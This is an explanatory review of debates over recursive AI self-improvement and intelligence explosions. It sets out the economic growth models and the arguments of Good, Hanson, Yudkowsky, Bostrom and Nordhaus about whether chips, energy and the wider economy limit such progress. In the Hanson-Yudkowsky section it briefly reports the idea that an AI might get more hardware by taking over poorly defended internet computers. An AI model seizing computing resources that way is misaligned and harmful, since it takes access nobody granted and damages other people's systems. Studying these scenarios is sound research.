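# Recursive self-improvement in AI and its dependence on the physical economy

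## What computer scientists and economists disagree about

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do research that makes their successors more capable. AI systems already do some of this work. Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI systems wrote a few percent of the approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Many computer scientists expect the process to speed up, with each generation of AI building the next one faster, until advances that used to take years take months. Many economists doubt this because research tends to get harder as a field matures, and because AI runs on chips, electricity and data centres, which take years to build.

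The dispute involves two separate questions. The first is whether AI systems doing AI research would still improve at a rising pace if the stock of chips stayed fixed and no company hired another researcher. The second is how much more the economy would produce if AI became enormously more intelligent while mines, factories, hospitals and building sites kept growing by a few percent a year.

Computer scientists and economists disagree about how strongly AI progress depends on growth in physical inputs, and about how strongly the output it yields depends on them. One dependence can be weak while the other is strong. An AI that improves quickly on existing chips might design a thousand promising drugs in an afternoon, but hospitals would still need years to test them on patients.

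### Who holds which view

Economists and AI experts made similar forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), which surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts and others between October 2025 and February 2026. Economists gave a 61% chance, and AI experts 62%, that AI in 2030 would at least finish coding tasks that take a person five days and run laboratories with some autonomy. But according to the working paper of the same name, the median respondent in every group, including employees of AI companies, expected the American economy to grow by only 2.5% a year, compared with about 2.0% in the usual official and private forecasts. The experts' disagreement came mainly from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy.

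The survey also described a much faster scenario, in which AI beats all humans at many tasks by 2030 and robots do nearly all industrial work faster than people. The median economist forecast growth of 3.5% a year in this scenario. Economists' reasons for their growth forecasts included the supply of chips and energy and the years it takes to build power plants, data centres and robot factories. The 3.5% forecast is hard to reconcile with growth theory. Trammell and Korinek, two economists who reviewed the theory, conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise growth dramatically even if research were not automated, while automating research alone might not. For growth to be only 3.5% in this scenario, something would have to keep the robots from multiplying for a long time.

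Economists disagree widely among themselves about how much AI will raise growth. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) contrasts the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, who projects that AI will raise American productivity by a total of 0.71% over ten years, with Anton Korinek, whose scenarios reach growth of 18% in a single year. Korinek also co-wrote *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026), in which one simulation reaches infinite output within six years. Charles Jones of Stanford is among the best-known sceptics, but the scepticism is largely about timing. According to a summary by Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, a model that Jones built with Christopher Tonetti may still end in explosive growth after a delay of 75 years.

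Not all AI researchers expect a runaway process. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Sixteen raised technical doubts about explosive growth, though only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Academics were more doubtful than staff at the leading companies. The sample is small (182 people were invited), and AI has advanced a lot since the interviews. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, still expects friction to prevent a runaway process. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert argues that as companies apply more computation and more AI agents to a problem, more of the effort is wasted or repeated.

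### Production functions and the return to research

Comparing these positions requires a few concepts from economics. A production function gives the amount of output for any combination of inputs, such as the number of loaves a bakery can make with given amounts of flour, ovens and working hours. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another increases by 1%. If 1% more working hours, with the same ovens and flour, yields 0.6% more bread, the elasticity of bread with respect to labour is 0.6.

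Economists treat research as production too. In AI, the inputs are researchers, human or artificial, and experimental compute, the computation companies use for research trials. The output is better technology. The return to research is the percentage gain in a technology from one percent more cumulative research effort. When both grow steadily, it equals the technology's growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation it takes to reach a given level of AI capability. If algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, the return to research is 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from roughly these figures.

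### Shoes, chips and ideas

A factory with ten left shoes and a million right shoes can sell only ten pairs, and more right shoes will not help. Inputs like these are complements, and the scarce one is a bottleneck. Red and blue pencils are closer to substitutes, because for most purposes a person who runs out of one can use the other. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero for left and right shoes, below one for complements in general, and above one for substitutes.

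Economists usually build this number into a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. With two inputs of equal weight, intelligence I and physical production P, output is

Y = (½·I^ρ + ½·P^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). Let both inputs start at 1, so that output is also 1, and then increase intelligence alone.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the intelligence | Output with 1,000 times | Output with unlimited intelligence |
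|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (shoes) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | just under 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | unlimited |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | unlimited |

If the elasticity of substitution between intelligence and physical inputs is 0.5, a thousandfold increase in intelligence does not quite double output, and further increases add little. This is intelligence saturation, the central idea of *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*, a Brookings Institution working paper. If the elasticity is 2, output has no ceiling. Much of the disagreement about output therefore depends on this elasticity, which nobody has measured for an economy with very capable AI.

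The same function can also describe AI's own progress, with research labour in place of intelligence and experimental compute in place of physical production. The elasticity may be quite different for these inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from data on four leading AI companies. In their baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so AI researchers could make progress without many more chips. But if progress depends on experiments as large as the biggest training runs, a shortage of chips may limit it however many AI researchers there are.

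The function also takes as given which work is "intelligence" and which is not, although automation changes that division. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do very quickly but only after a person decides which matrix to invert. An AI that also chose the matrix would remove that bottleneck, but the next one would remain. Davidson and co-authors accept that bottlenecks matter, but argue in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that machines could take over new tasks fast enough to offset the slowdown.

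Growth theory allows for explosive growth because ideas, unlike chips, are non-rival. Once somebody finds a better training algorithm, every data centre can use it at the same time, and it never wears out. A chip is a rival input because running one experiment on it prevents it from running another. A country that doubles its factories, machines and workers can double its output without any new ideas, by copying what it already does. If its stock of ideas grows as well, output more than doubles. In an economy where machines build machines and also find the ideas, that extra output can go into still more machines. But finding ideas takes rival inputs, which for AI are chips and electricity, so physical limits still matter.

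### Three growth regimes

Let S stand for the quality of AI software. A very simple model of software that improves itself is

dS/dt = S^(1−b)

The left side is the speed of improvement. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, S^(−b), which behaves differently depending on the sign of b. If b is positive, the growth rate falls as S rises, so progress never stops but each doubling takes longer than the last. If b is zero, the growth rate is constant and S grows exponentially. If b is negative, each doubling is quicker than the one before, and the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. S then becomes infinite at a definite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

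The table starts each case at S = 1 with the same initial growth rate of 100% per unit of time.

| b | S at time 1 | S at time 1.9 | S at time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 36 |
| 0 | 2.7 | 6.7 | about 22,000 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 400 | none: S became infinite at time 2 |

The cases look alike early on. An observer at time 1 with noisy data would have trouble telling the first two apart, which is one reason past trends have not settled the disagreement.

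Chan and colleagues derive b from a standard equation with two parameters. β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find, and λ measures how much faster research goes with more research labour. If AI does all the research, and the amount of AI labour rises in proportion to software quality, then b = β − λ. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, and it is above 1 exactly when b is below zero. Averaging estimates from three subfields of AI, they take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes b equal to −0.39. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, software would be improving ten times as fast after about 17 months, and its quality in the model would become infinite about two months later.

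Chan and colleagues do not believe the calculation's infinite result, because some problems have to be solved in sequence, hardware has a top speed, and the return to research must fall below 1 at some point. The calculation is useful only for the period before the model breaks down. Even for that period, it rests on thin data, since the plausible range for the return to research extends well below 1 in two of the three subfields.

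### Why a feedback loop is not enough

Progress won't necessarily accelerate if AI improves AI, because further improvements can become harder to find. Better chips have long powered the tools that engineers use to design better chips, yet the industry still needed more and more researchers to keep up its rate of progress.

Whether growth speeds up depends on the strength of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues show that this strength is the product of the elasticities along the loop: how much better software raises AI capability, how much capability raises research effort, and how much effort improves software. A low elasticity at any step lowers the whole product. Suppose λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 as before, but AI does only part of the research, so that 1% better software adds 0.5% to effective research labour instead of the full 1%. Then b = 1.01 − 0.5 × 1.40 = 0.31, and growth slows down.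 AI is improving AI in both cases, but growth speeds up only if 1% better software adds more than about 0.72% to effective research labour.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that AI's self-improvement was still too weak to sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Acceleration would sustain itself if one more point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Reported gains since early 2025 imply about 9%, based on a survey of Anthropic staff. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey overstates the benefit, but also that the true number is rising.

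AI can progress quickly even with b above zero, as long as companies keep adding chips and people from outside the loop, which fairly describes the years up to 2025. Once those outside inputs stop growing, progress fades if b is above zero but not if it is below zero.

### Automation, acceleration and explosion

Full automation of AI research means that AI systems can do all the work of human AI researchers at no greater cost. The definition covers only what AI systems can do, so companies might still employ human researchers for other reasons. I. J. Good, the mathematician who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, thought one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues argue that it may not, because diminishing returns or a bottleneck can keep b above zero even after full automation.

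Self-sustaining acceleration, the case where b is below zero, means that AI progress keeps speeding up while outside inputs such as human researchers and chips stay fixed. It could begin before full automation if AI did enough of the work, and it could also end early. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system with two necessary processes that each use half of the total computation. If AI can improve only one of them, the total gain can never exceed a factor of two, so what looked like the start of an explosion would be only a brief acceleration.

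An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration large enough to carry AI far beyond human ability, but usage varies. Chan and colleagues use the term for any dramatic AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of progress into months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes an intermediate case in which growth outruns every exponential without reaching a singularity. For instance, if the growth rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of S, S stays finite at every date but soon becomes enormous.

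Explosive growth, by contrast, usually means that economic output grows at a rate that keeps rising. An intelligence explosion does not guarantee this. AI might improve quickly at tasks that computers can check automatically, such as optimising code, but much more slowly at the messier work that makes up most of the economy. Limited physical production can also prevent explosive growth on its own. If b is −0.39 for software and the elasticity of substitution between intelligence and physical production is 0.5, as in the examples above, and physical production is held fixed, then software quality goes to infinity in about 19 months while output at most doubles.

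## 1965–2014: the argument for an intelligence explosion and the first economic objections

### Good's argument and its missing premise

The argument for an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the hard part would be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than an ordinary baby. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected fields like medicine to make "giant strides every month" after that, and guessed that all of this would happen in 1978.

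The better-known version, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), is shorter:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So the machine can design better machines than people can. Since people designed the first one, it can design a machine better than itself.
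4. The better machine is also a better designer, so the process repeats, and machines leave human intelligence far behind.

If people can build the first machine, the second and third steps are hard to dispute. The fourth step requires that improvements not get harder faster than the designers get better, a premise Good did not state. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third 5% better than the second, the fourth 2.5% better than the third, and so on. Every machine designs a better successor, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. If each machine is instead 10% better than the last, fifty redesigns raise ability more than a hundredfold.

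In the 1962 essay, Good considered a possible ceiling. A brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, just as a business can grow too large. Good thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. An editor of the volume added a note that some scientific problems, such as psychical research, might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. Economists still make this point about difficulty. Neither Good nor the editor discussed who would manufacture the larger machines or how long that would take.

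### Machines that speed up Moore's law

Ray Solomonoff, a researcher on machine learning, turned the loop into equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from Moore's law, here the steady exponential fall in the cost of computing. The model begins when machines can do the work of human computer scientists and join them in making computing cheaper still. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, where the human part counts as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the yearly spending on artificial researchers. Then

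dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

According to the first equation, the same budget buys more artificial researchers each year as computing gets cheaper. According to the second, computing power per dollar grows at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that the human community alone would double x every four years. Dividing one equation by the other gives R·dx = A·c·dc. Integrating that and substituting it into the first equation gives

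dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the squared term dominates, and c becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive budget, even one that never grows. With R at 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy as much research capacity as the whole human community has, and c becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes about 21 and a half, less than five times as long as with the full budget.

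Solomonoff forecast a growth factor of at least 100 rather than taking the infinity literally. He considered the critical assumption to be that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. That trend had depended on a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reduces the model to a simpler example in which computers do all the research needed to make computers faster. Each time their speed doubles, the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on.

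| Doubling | Time it takes | Time since the start | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4 |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8 |
| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 years | 16 |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 1.4 days short of 4 years | 1,024 |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 2 minutes short of 4 years | about 1 million |

Each doubling takes half the time left before the end of the fourth year. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

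The example works only if every doubling takes the same amount of thinking, which is the premise missing from Good's argument. If each doubling took 50% more thinking than the last, the doublings would take 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, for a total of eight years instead of four. If each took twice as much thinking as the last, every doubling would take two years, which is ordinary exponential growth with no explosion. If each took three times as much, progress would slow down. The chip industry's growing need for researchers suggests that later doublings did take more thinking.

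Physical delays also slow the doublings. If six months of every doubling go into building a chip factory, and faster thinking cannot shorten them, then no doubling takes less than six months, and computers complete just under three doublings in the first four years. Ord objects more generally that infinite growth in such models requires the time around the whole loop to shrink towards zero.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, wrote a similar model without reference to budgets. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for computer speed, and assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed, so that V = e^W. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add to it as well, in proportion to their speed, then

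dW/dt = 1 + V

At first V is tiny and the curve looks like Moore's law growth. Then the computers' contribution overtakes the human one, and speed becomes infinite at a finite date.

Moravec called the assumption V = e^W "surely too optimistic". It treats innovations as independent, so that the gains from a better sorting method, chip layout and circuit multiply, whereas new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. If speed rises only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential and there is no singularity. Moravec restored the singularity by supposing that the speed of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge, so that total computing power grows as the square of knowledge. This assumption is partly physical, because someone has to build the extra computers.

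Moravec's *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) considers knowledge that grows at a rate equal to its own size raised to some power. Any power above 1, however slightly, leads to a singularity. It arrives at time 1 for a power of 2, time 10 for a power of 1.1 and time 100 for a power of 1.01. At a power of exactly 1, there is no singularity. This threshold is the same as b = 0 in the equation for self-improving software.

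The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the singularity, doubted that theory could justify a power above 1, in an exchange reported in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009). He argued that a network's value to each user grows only with the logarithm of its size, which makes growth faster than exponential but never infinite. Sandberg found that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth across the models. But whether returns to research do increase is an empirical question, and neither Solomonoff nor Moravec had evidence that they do.

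### Hanson's model of an economy with machine workers

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, asked what would happen to the whole economy if machines could do human jobs. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* dates from the late 1990s, and an announcement of the work went out in September 1998 as Hanson's *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. In the simplest version, output is

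Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

where A is general technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, such as factories, roads and education. The exponents are the elasticities of output with respect to each input. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them.

As long as computing is expensive, nobody builds machine workers, because people are cheaper. Ordinary computers complement human labour, and wages rise with output per person. But computer prices keep falling until an investor can earn as much from a machine worker as from an ordinary computer. Investors can then add labour as fast as they want. Wages fall along with the price of computers, though people who own capital may still get richer.

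Let a be the growth rate of general technology, h that of the human population, and p the rate at which computer prices fall. In the long run the economy grows at these rates:

Before machine workers: (a + α·h + γ·p) / (1 − β − γ)

With machine workers: (a + (α + γ)·p) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Hanson took α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02. He assumed that technology grows by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 35%. The first formula gives 2.07% divided by 0.48, or growth of 4.3% a year, which doubles the economy every 16 years. The second gives 10.4% divided by 0.23, or 45% a year, which doubles it every 18 months.

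Most of the jump comes from the numerator, because the rapid fall in computer prices now affects inputs with a combined elasticity of 0.27, up from a single input with an elasticity of 0.02. The denominator also halves, because slow-growing human labour no longer holds back the returns to the other inputs.

Hanson meant these figures to be conservative. If people keep some jobs, with an elasticity of 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. In a variation where technology improves with production experience, lowering the human elasticity from 0.25 to just 0.24 turns steady growth into continual acceleration. Hanson left this variation out of the main results so that readers would not suspect they came from a peculiar model.

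Two other assumptions in the model are far from conservative. Investors get any machine worker, factory or road as soon as they pay for it, and other capital has to grow as fast as output, so an economy that doubles every 18 months also doubles its factories and roads every 18 months. The model therefore assumes that the physical economy can keep up, which later sceptics doubt. A more detailed version has many types of jobs, each of which becomes more valuable when the others are done better. But the elasticity of substitution between jobs is exactly 1, so no single job can cap output.

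Hanson made the case without equations in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). He compared tasks to a landscape, with those where people have the greatest advantage, such as gourmet cooking, on the high ground. Machines are a rising sea. As it rises, machines take over the flooded tasks, and the tasks still on dry land become more valuable. So far the gain has mostly outweighed the loss. But if many jobs lie on a wide plateau because they all need roughly human-level thinking, a small further rise floods them all at once.

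Growth would then speed up for three reasons. Factories can make machine workers much faster than families and schools can raise human ones. The cost of a new worker would fall as fast as the cost of computing, which falls faster than the economy grows. And a bigger computer industry would innovate faster. None of this requires machines smarter than people. Hanson expected the first machine workers to be emulations, computer copies of scanned human brains, but as of 2026 other kinds of AI are ahead.

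The same essay contains an objection to stories in which one invention changes everything. Improving one part of a large system usually does little for the whole. Farming, mining, energy and construction each account for only a few percent of a rich economy, so even a huge improvement in one of them would add little to growth. Labour is different because wages make up about two-thirds of all income.

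Hanson also looked for a pattern in history. The hunting economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 900 and the industrial economy every 15. Hanson wrote that if the next change sped up growth by a similar factor, 60 to 250, the economy would double every week to every month. Dividing 15 years by those factors actually gives about three weeks to three months. The evidence for a third jump is thin, since it consists of two earlier jumps, one of them dated by very rough population estimates.

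### Can one project outgrow the economy?

Hanson had the best-known debate on the subject with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Both expected growth far faster than today's. Yudkowsky thought one project's AI could improve largely on its own and leave everyone else behind, perhaps very quickly. Hanson thought that any project would depend on tools, suppliers and knowledge spread across an economy that improves together.

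Yudkowsky argues that the human brain, which evolution built, produced writing, science and machines, but that none of these rebuilt the brain. People still think with roughly the same brains as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own code would have no such fixed part. Kaj Sotala, summarizing the debate in the same volume, illustrates the difference with a bond, whose total earnings rise in a straight line if the owner spends the interest every year but exponentially if the owner reinvests it.

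Reinvestment helps only if the returns are good, and Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence that they are. Human and chimpanzee brains have a similar architecture, and the human brain is about three times as large as that of a typical primate of our size. These modest changes, under roughly constant evolutionary pressure, had enormous effects. An AI might also get more hardware by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet, without waiting for anyone to build more.

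Yudkowsky admitted that feedback can stop producing improvements. A compiler that turns code into faster code can speed itself up once, but then has nothing left to improve. EURISKO, an AI program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, also ran out of useful changes. He concluded that a self-improving AI should "either flatline or blow up", because steady progress at a pace people could follow would need exactly the right degree of diminishing returns.

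That conclusion holds only for a system that does most of the improving itself. Up to 2026, AI has still depended on researchers and chips from outside the self-improvement loop, and its progress has most resembled a path that Yudkowsky considered possible but less likely, in which human researchers improve AI smoothly.

Hanson's strongest example was a real attempt at a self-improving project. In the 1960s the engineer Douglas Engelbart led a team that built computer tools and used them to build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, long before they were widely known. If a small group could take over the world through such mutual improvement, this team looked like a good candidate, but Engelbart lost most of the funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have helped much,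 because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of builders and users.

Hanson added economic reasons why a leader rarely gets far ahead. Firms buy inputs from one another, so a winner's suppliers gain as well. Information leaks to competitors, and shared standards help them use it. Feedback loops are also familiar in economics. A larger population produces more inventors, and cheaper transport creates larger markets, which make production cheaper, but neither loop has led to one group taking over the world.

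Yudkowsky replied that none of these examples involved improving the human brain. Engelbart's tools helped engineers but did not make them smarter or faster thinkers. Yudkowsky suggested that the last fifty years of progress in computing would have taken less time if the researchers themselves had run on the latest chips. Adding more people is no substitute for faster thinking, because some work cannot be divided among them. He expected an advanced AI to get around the need for factories by inventing machines that build things molecule by molecule and copy themselves. This is the weak point of his reply, because it removes the dependence on the physical economy by assuming a technology that nobody has built. He also did not explain how quickly even a brilliant designer could get such a machine working.

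Hanson answered that economists can already account for faster minds by counting them as more labour, and that a new theory should first be shown to work on familiar cases. If changes to the thinking process matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, but the data show jumps of similar size. It is also implausible that writing caused farming, because few early farmers could write.

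Yudkowsky objected that population and output are poor measures of how good a design is. For example, a new kind of wolf that hunts 20% better but needs 10% more energy may spread until there are fewer wolves. The objection is fair for wolves, but it also removes the main historical evidence that could have supported the theory. Hanson's evidence was incomplete too, because Engelbart's project shows that a small team with good tools can fail, but those tools did not do the research themselves.

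### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

After the debate, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to state the question so that evidence might settle it. He framed it in terms of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", which are what an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and then uses these to improve itself again. The philosopher David Chalmers had already named Good's missing premise the proportionality thesis. It holds that if designers become more intelligent by some amount, the systems they can design become more intelligent by the same amount. Yudkowsky points out that Hanson's growth model does not address this because it has no machines smarter than people.

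Yudkowsky explains the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. It dies out if k is below 1 and grows by itself if k is above 1. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because it needed the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that come out late, without which k was only 0.9946. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to bring k to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

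For AI, Yudkowsky describes three cases:

- **k below 1.** Improvements get exponentially harder. For instance, a million units of work might yield a gain of 6, the logarithm of a million. Reinvesting that gain raises it only to about 6.000003. Millions of machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one of them.
- **k slightly above 1.** AI raises economic growth gradually, because no single system contributes more than a small part of the world's research. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed it.
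- **k far above 1, with quick returns.** The AI rewrites its software or gets hold of existing computers, and becomes much more intelligent before anyone has built a new chip factory.

A loop that runs through chip factories may have good returns and still be slow because each round takes years, much as delayed neutrons slow a nuclear chain reaction. A loop that runs through software on existing chips can be fast, but only if its returns are high enough without new chips. Yudkowsky's third case is therefore a self-sustaining acceleration.

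The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the question its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. This effort comes from the project's staff, the rest of the world and, increasingly, the system itself. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which the system begins to contribute the largest share. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so when it is high, a lot of effort produces a small gain.

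If the AI provides all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence, the ratio becomes the earlier equation for self-improving software, with recalcitrance proportional to intelligence raised to the power b. Growth accelerates only if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, for instance because each discovery makes the next one easier. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra effort only offsets the extra difficulty, and intelligence grows linearly.

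Bostrom thought that a takeoff, if one came, would probably be explosive. One reason was what Bostrom called a hardware overhang. If the software came late, the world would already have plenty of fast computers to run it on. This is an argument that self-improvement would depend only weakly on the physical economy at the start, but it covers only the computers already built by then.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom could put numbers on any of this, because intelligence had no agreed unit. Nobody could say whether an AI had become twice as intelligent or how much effort that had taken. Without such measurements, one could explain any outcome afterwards by recalcitrance, for example by saying that it must have been high if progress was slow. Fermi had calculated in advance that the reactor would start to sustain itself between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. Yudkowsky conceded that no such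 calculation was possible for AI, because nobody knew how hard it is to improve a general AI by adding resources or changing its algorithms. The proposed remedy was for each side to write down its curve of returns and check it against human evolution, Moore's law and the history of computer chess. There was no direct evidence yet, and the earliest example of AI helping to build AI that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites is from 2016.

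## 2015–2020: growth economists test the singularity hypothesis

Growth economists had more data than Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but it was about the economy, not AI. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won the Nobel Prize, worked out what a country's statistics should look like if computers were about to push growth up without limit. He then compared this with American figures. He took the singularity to begin when growth passes 20% a year.

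The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2012. This need not affect growth much, because computation can't replace food, and most goods still take labour, energy and materials. Nordhaus did not think energy set a firm limit, because the energy needed for one computation had fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the ENIAC, an early computer. In Nordhaus's analysis, the effect on growth depended mainly on the elasticity of substitution between information and everything else, both in what people buy and in how firms produce.

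### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy. Suppose a country produces only bread and haircuts, and people always want them in the same proportion. The amount of bread each baker makes doubles every decade, while the time a haircut takes stays the same.

| Decades | Bread per worker | Share of workers making bread | Total output |
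|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 1.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 20% | 1.60 |
| 3 | 8 | 11% | 1.78 |
| 4 | 16 | 6% | 1.88 |

If baking becomes ever more productive while haircutting does not, bakers become hairdressers, most spending goes on haircuts, and total output never quite doubles. This effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, occurs whenever the elasticity of substitution between the goods is below one, and growth then falls towards the rate of the slowest essential industry.

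With an elasticity above one, people buy so much more of the cheaper good that they spend a larger share of their money on it, and growth rises towards the rate of the fastest industry. Nordhaus called this "Baumol's cost euphoria", and it is the demand-side route to a singularity. If σ is the elasticity, and productivity grows at rate h₁ in information goods and h₂ in the rest, then spending on information relative to the rest grows at the rate

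(σ − 1)(h₁ − h₂)

With an elasticity of 1.25 and a productivity gap of 10 percentage points a year, the formula predicts that computers' share of American consumption grows by 2.5% a year. That would raise the share from about 2.0% in 2000 to 2.6% in 2010, which is almost exactly what happened. But this shift adds only about 0.06 percentage points to the yearly growth of consumption.

Nordhaus tested the demand side by checking whether Americans spent more or less on goods that became relatively cheap, using up to 90 categories of consumer spending since 1929. Over the whole period they spent less. Spending on a category rose about 0.44% for each extra 1% rise in its relative price, which suggests an elasticity below one. From 1990 to 2013 the relationship reversed, as a singularity would require, but it was not statistically significant. Among information goods, internet access gained a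 larger share of spending as it got cheaper, while video equipment lost share although its price fell by 11% a year. In a group of well-measured industries, shifts in spending lowered consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year, mostly because of petrol. Nordhaus scored the demand-side test as negative.

### The supply side and its six tests

For the supply side, Nordhaus adapted a model by Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and economics. In 1965 Simon expected computers to be able to do anything a person can do, but did not expect productivity to speed up greatly. Nordhaus thought that the first prediction, if true, would probably make the second one false. In the adapted model, output is

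Y = F(A·K, L)

where K is information capital, such as computers and software, A is its quality, and L is labour together with all other capital. If the elasticity of substitution between A·K and L is above one, information capital gradually earns almost all income, and output becomes nearly proportional to A·K. A fixed fraction of output then pays for new computers, each better than the last, and so the growth rate itself keeps rising. If the elasticity is below one, growth falls back to the growth rate of L.

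Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, fixed labour and computers that improve by 10% a year. Growth stays moderate for about 70 years and then shoots up. In year 80, wages rise by 200% a year, even though workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. The model implies six signs that a singularity is approaching.

| Expected sign | American data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight downward trend | Negative |
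| Capital's share of income rises | It rose by about 0.2 points a year after 1990, and by almost 0.5 after 2000 | Positive |
| Prices of capital goods fall ever faster relative to wages | They fell by 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 1.5% in the 1990s and 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Capital grows much faster than output | It grew more slowly than output in all three periods | Negative |
| Information capital makes up more of all capital | From 1990 to 2012 software rose from 0.7% to 1.6%, but information-processing equipment fell from 4.5% to 3.7% | Positive |
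| Wages grow faster | They grew by 1.8% a year, then 2.0%, then 1.1% | Negative |

Nordhaus then extrapolated the two positive trends. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%. At the pace since 2000, this would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. Nordhaus tentatively concluded that the singularity was not near.

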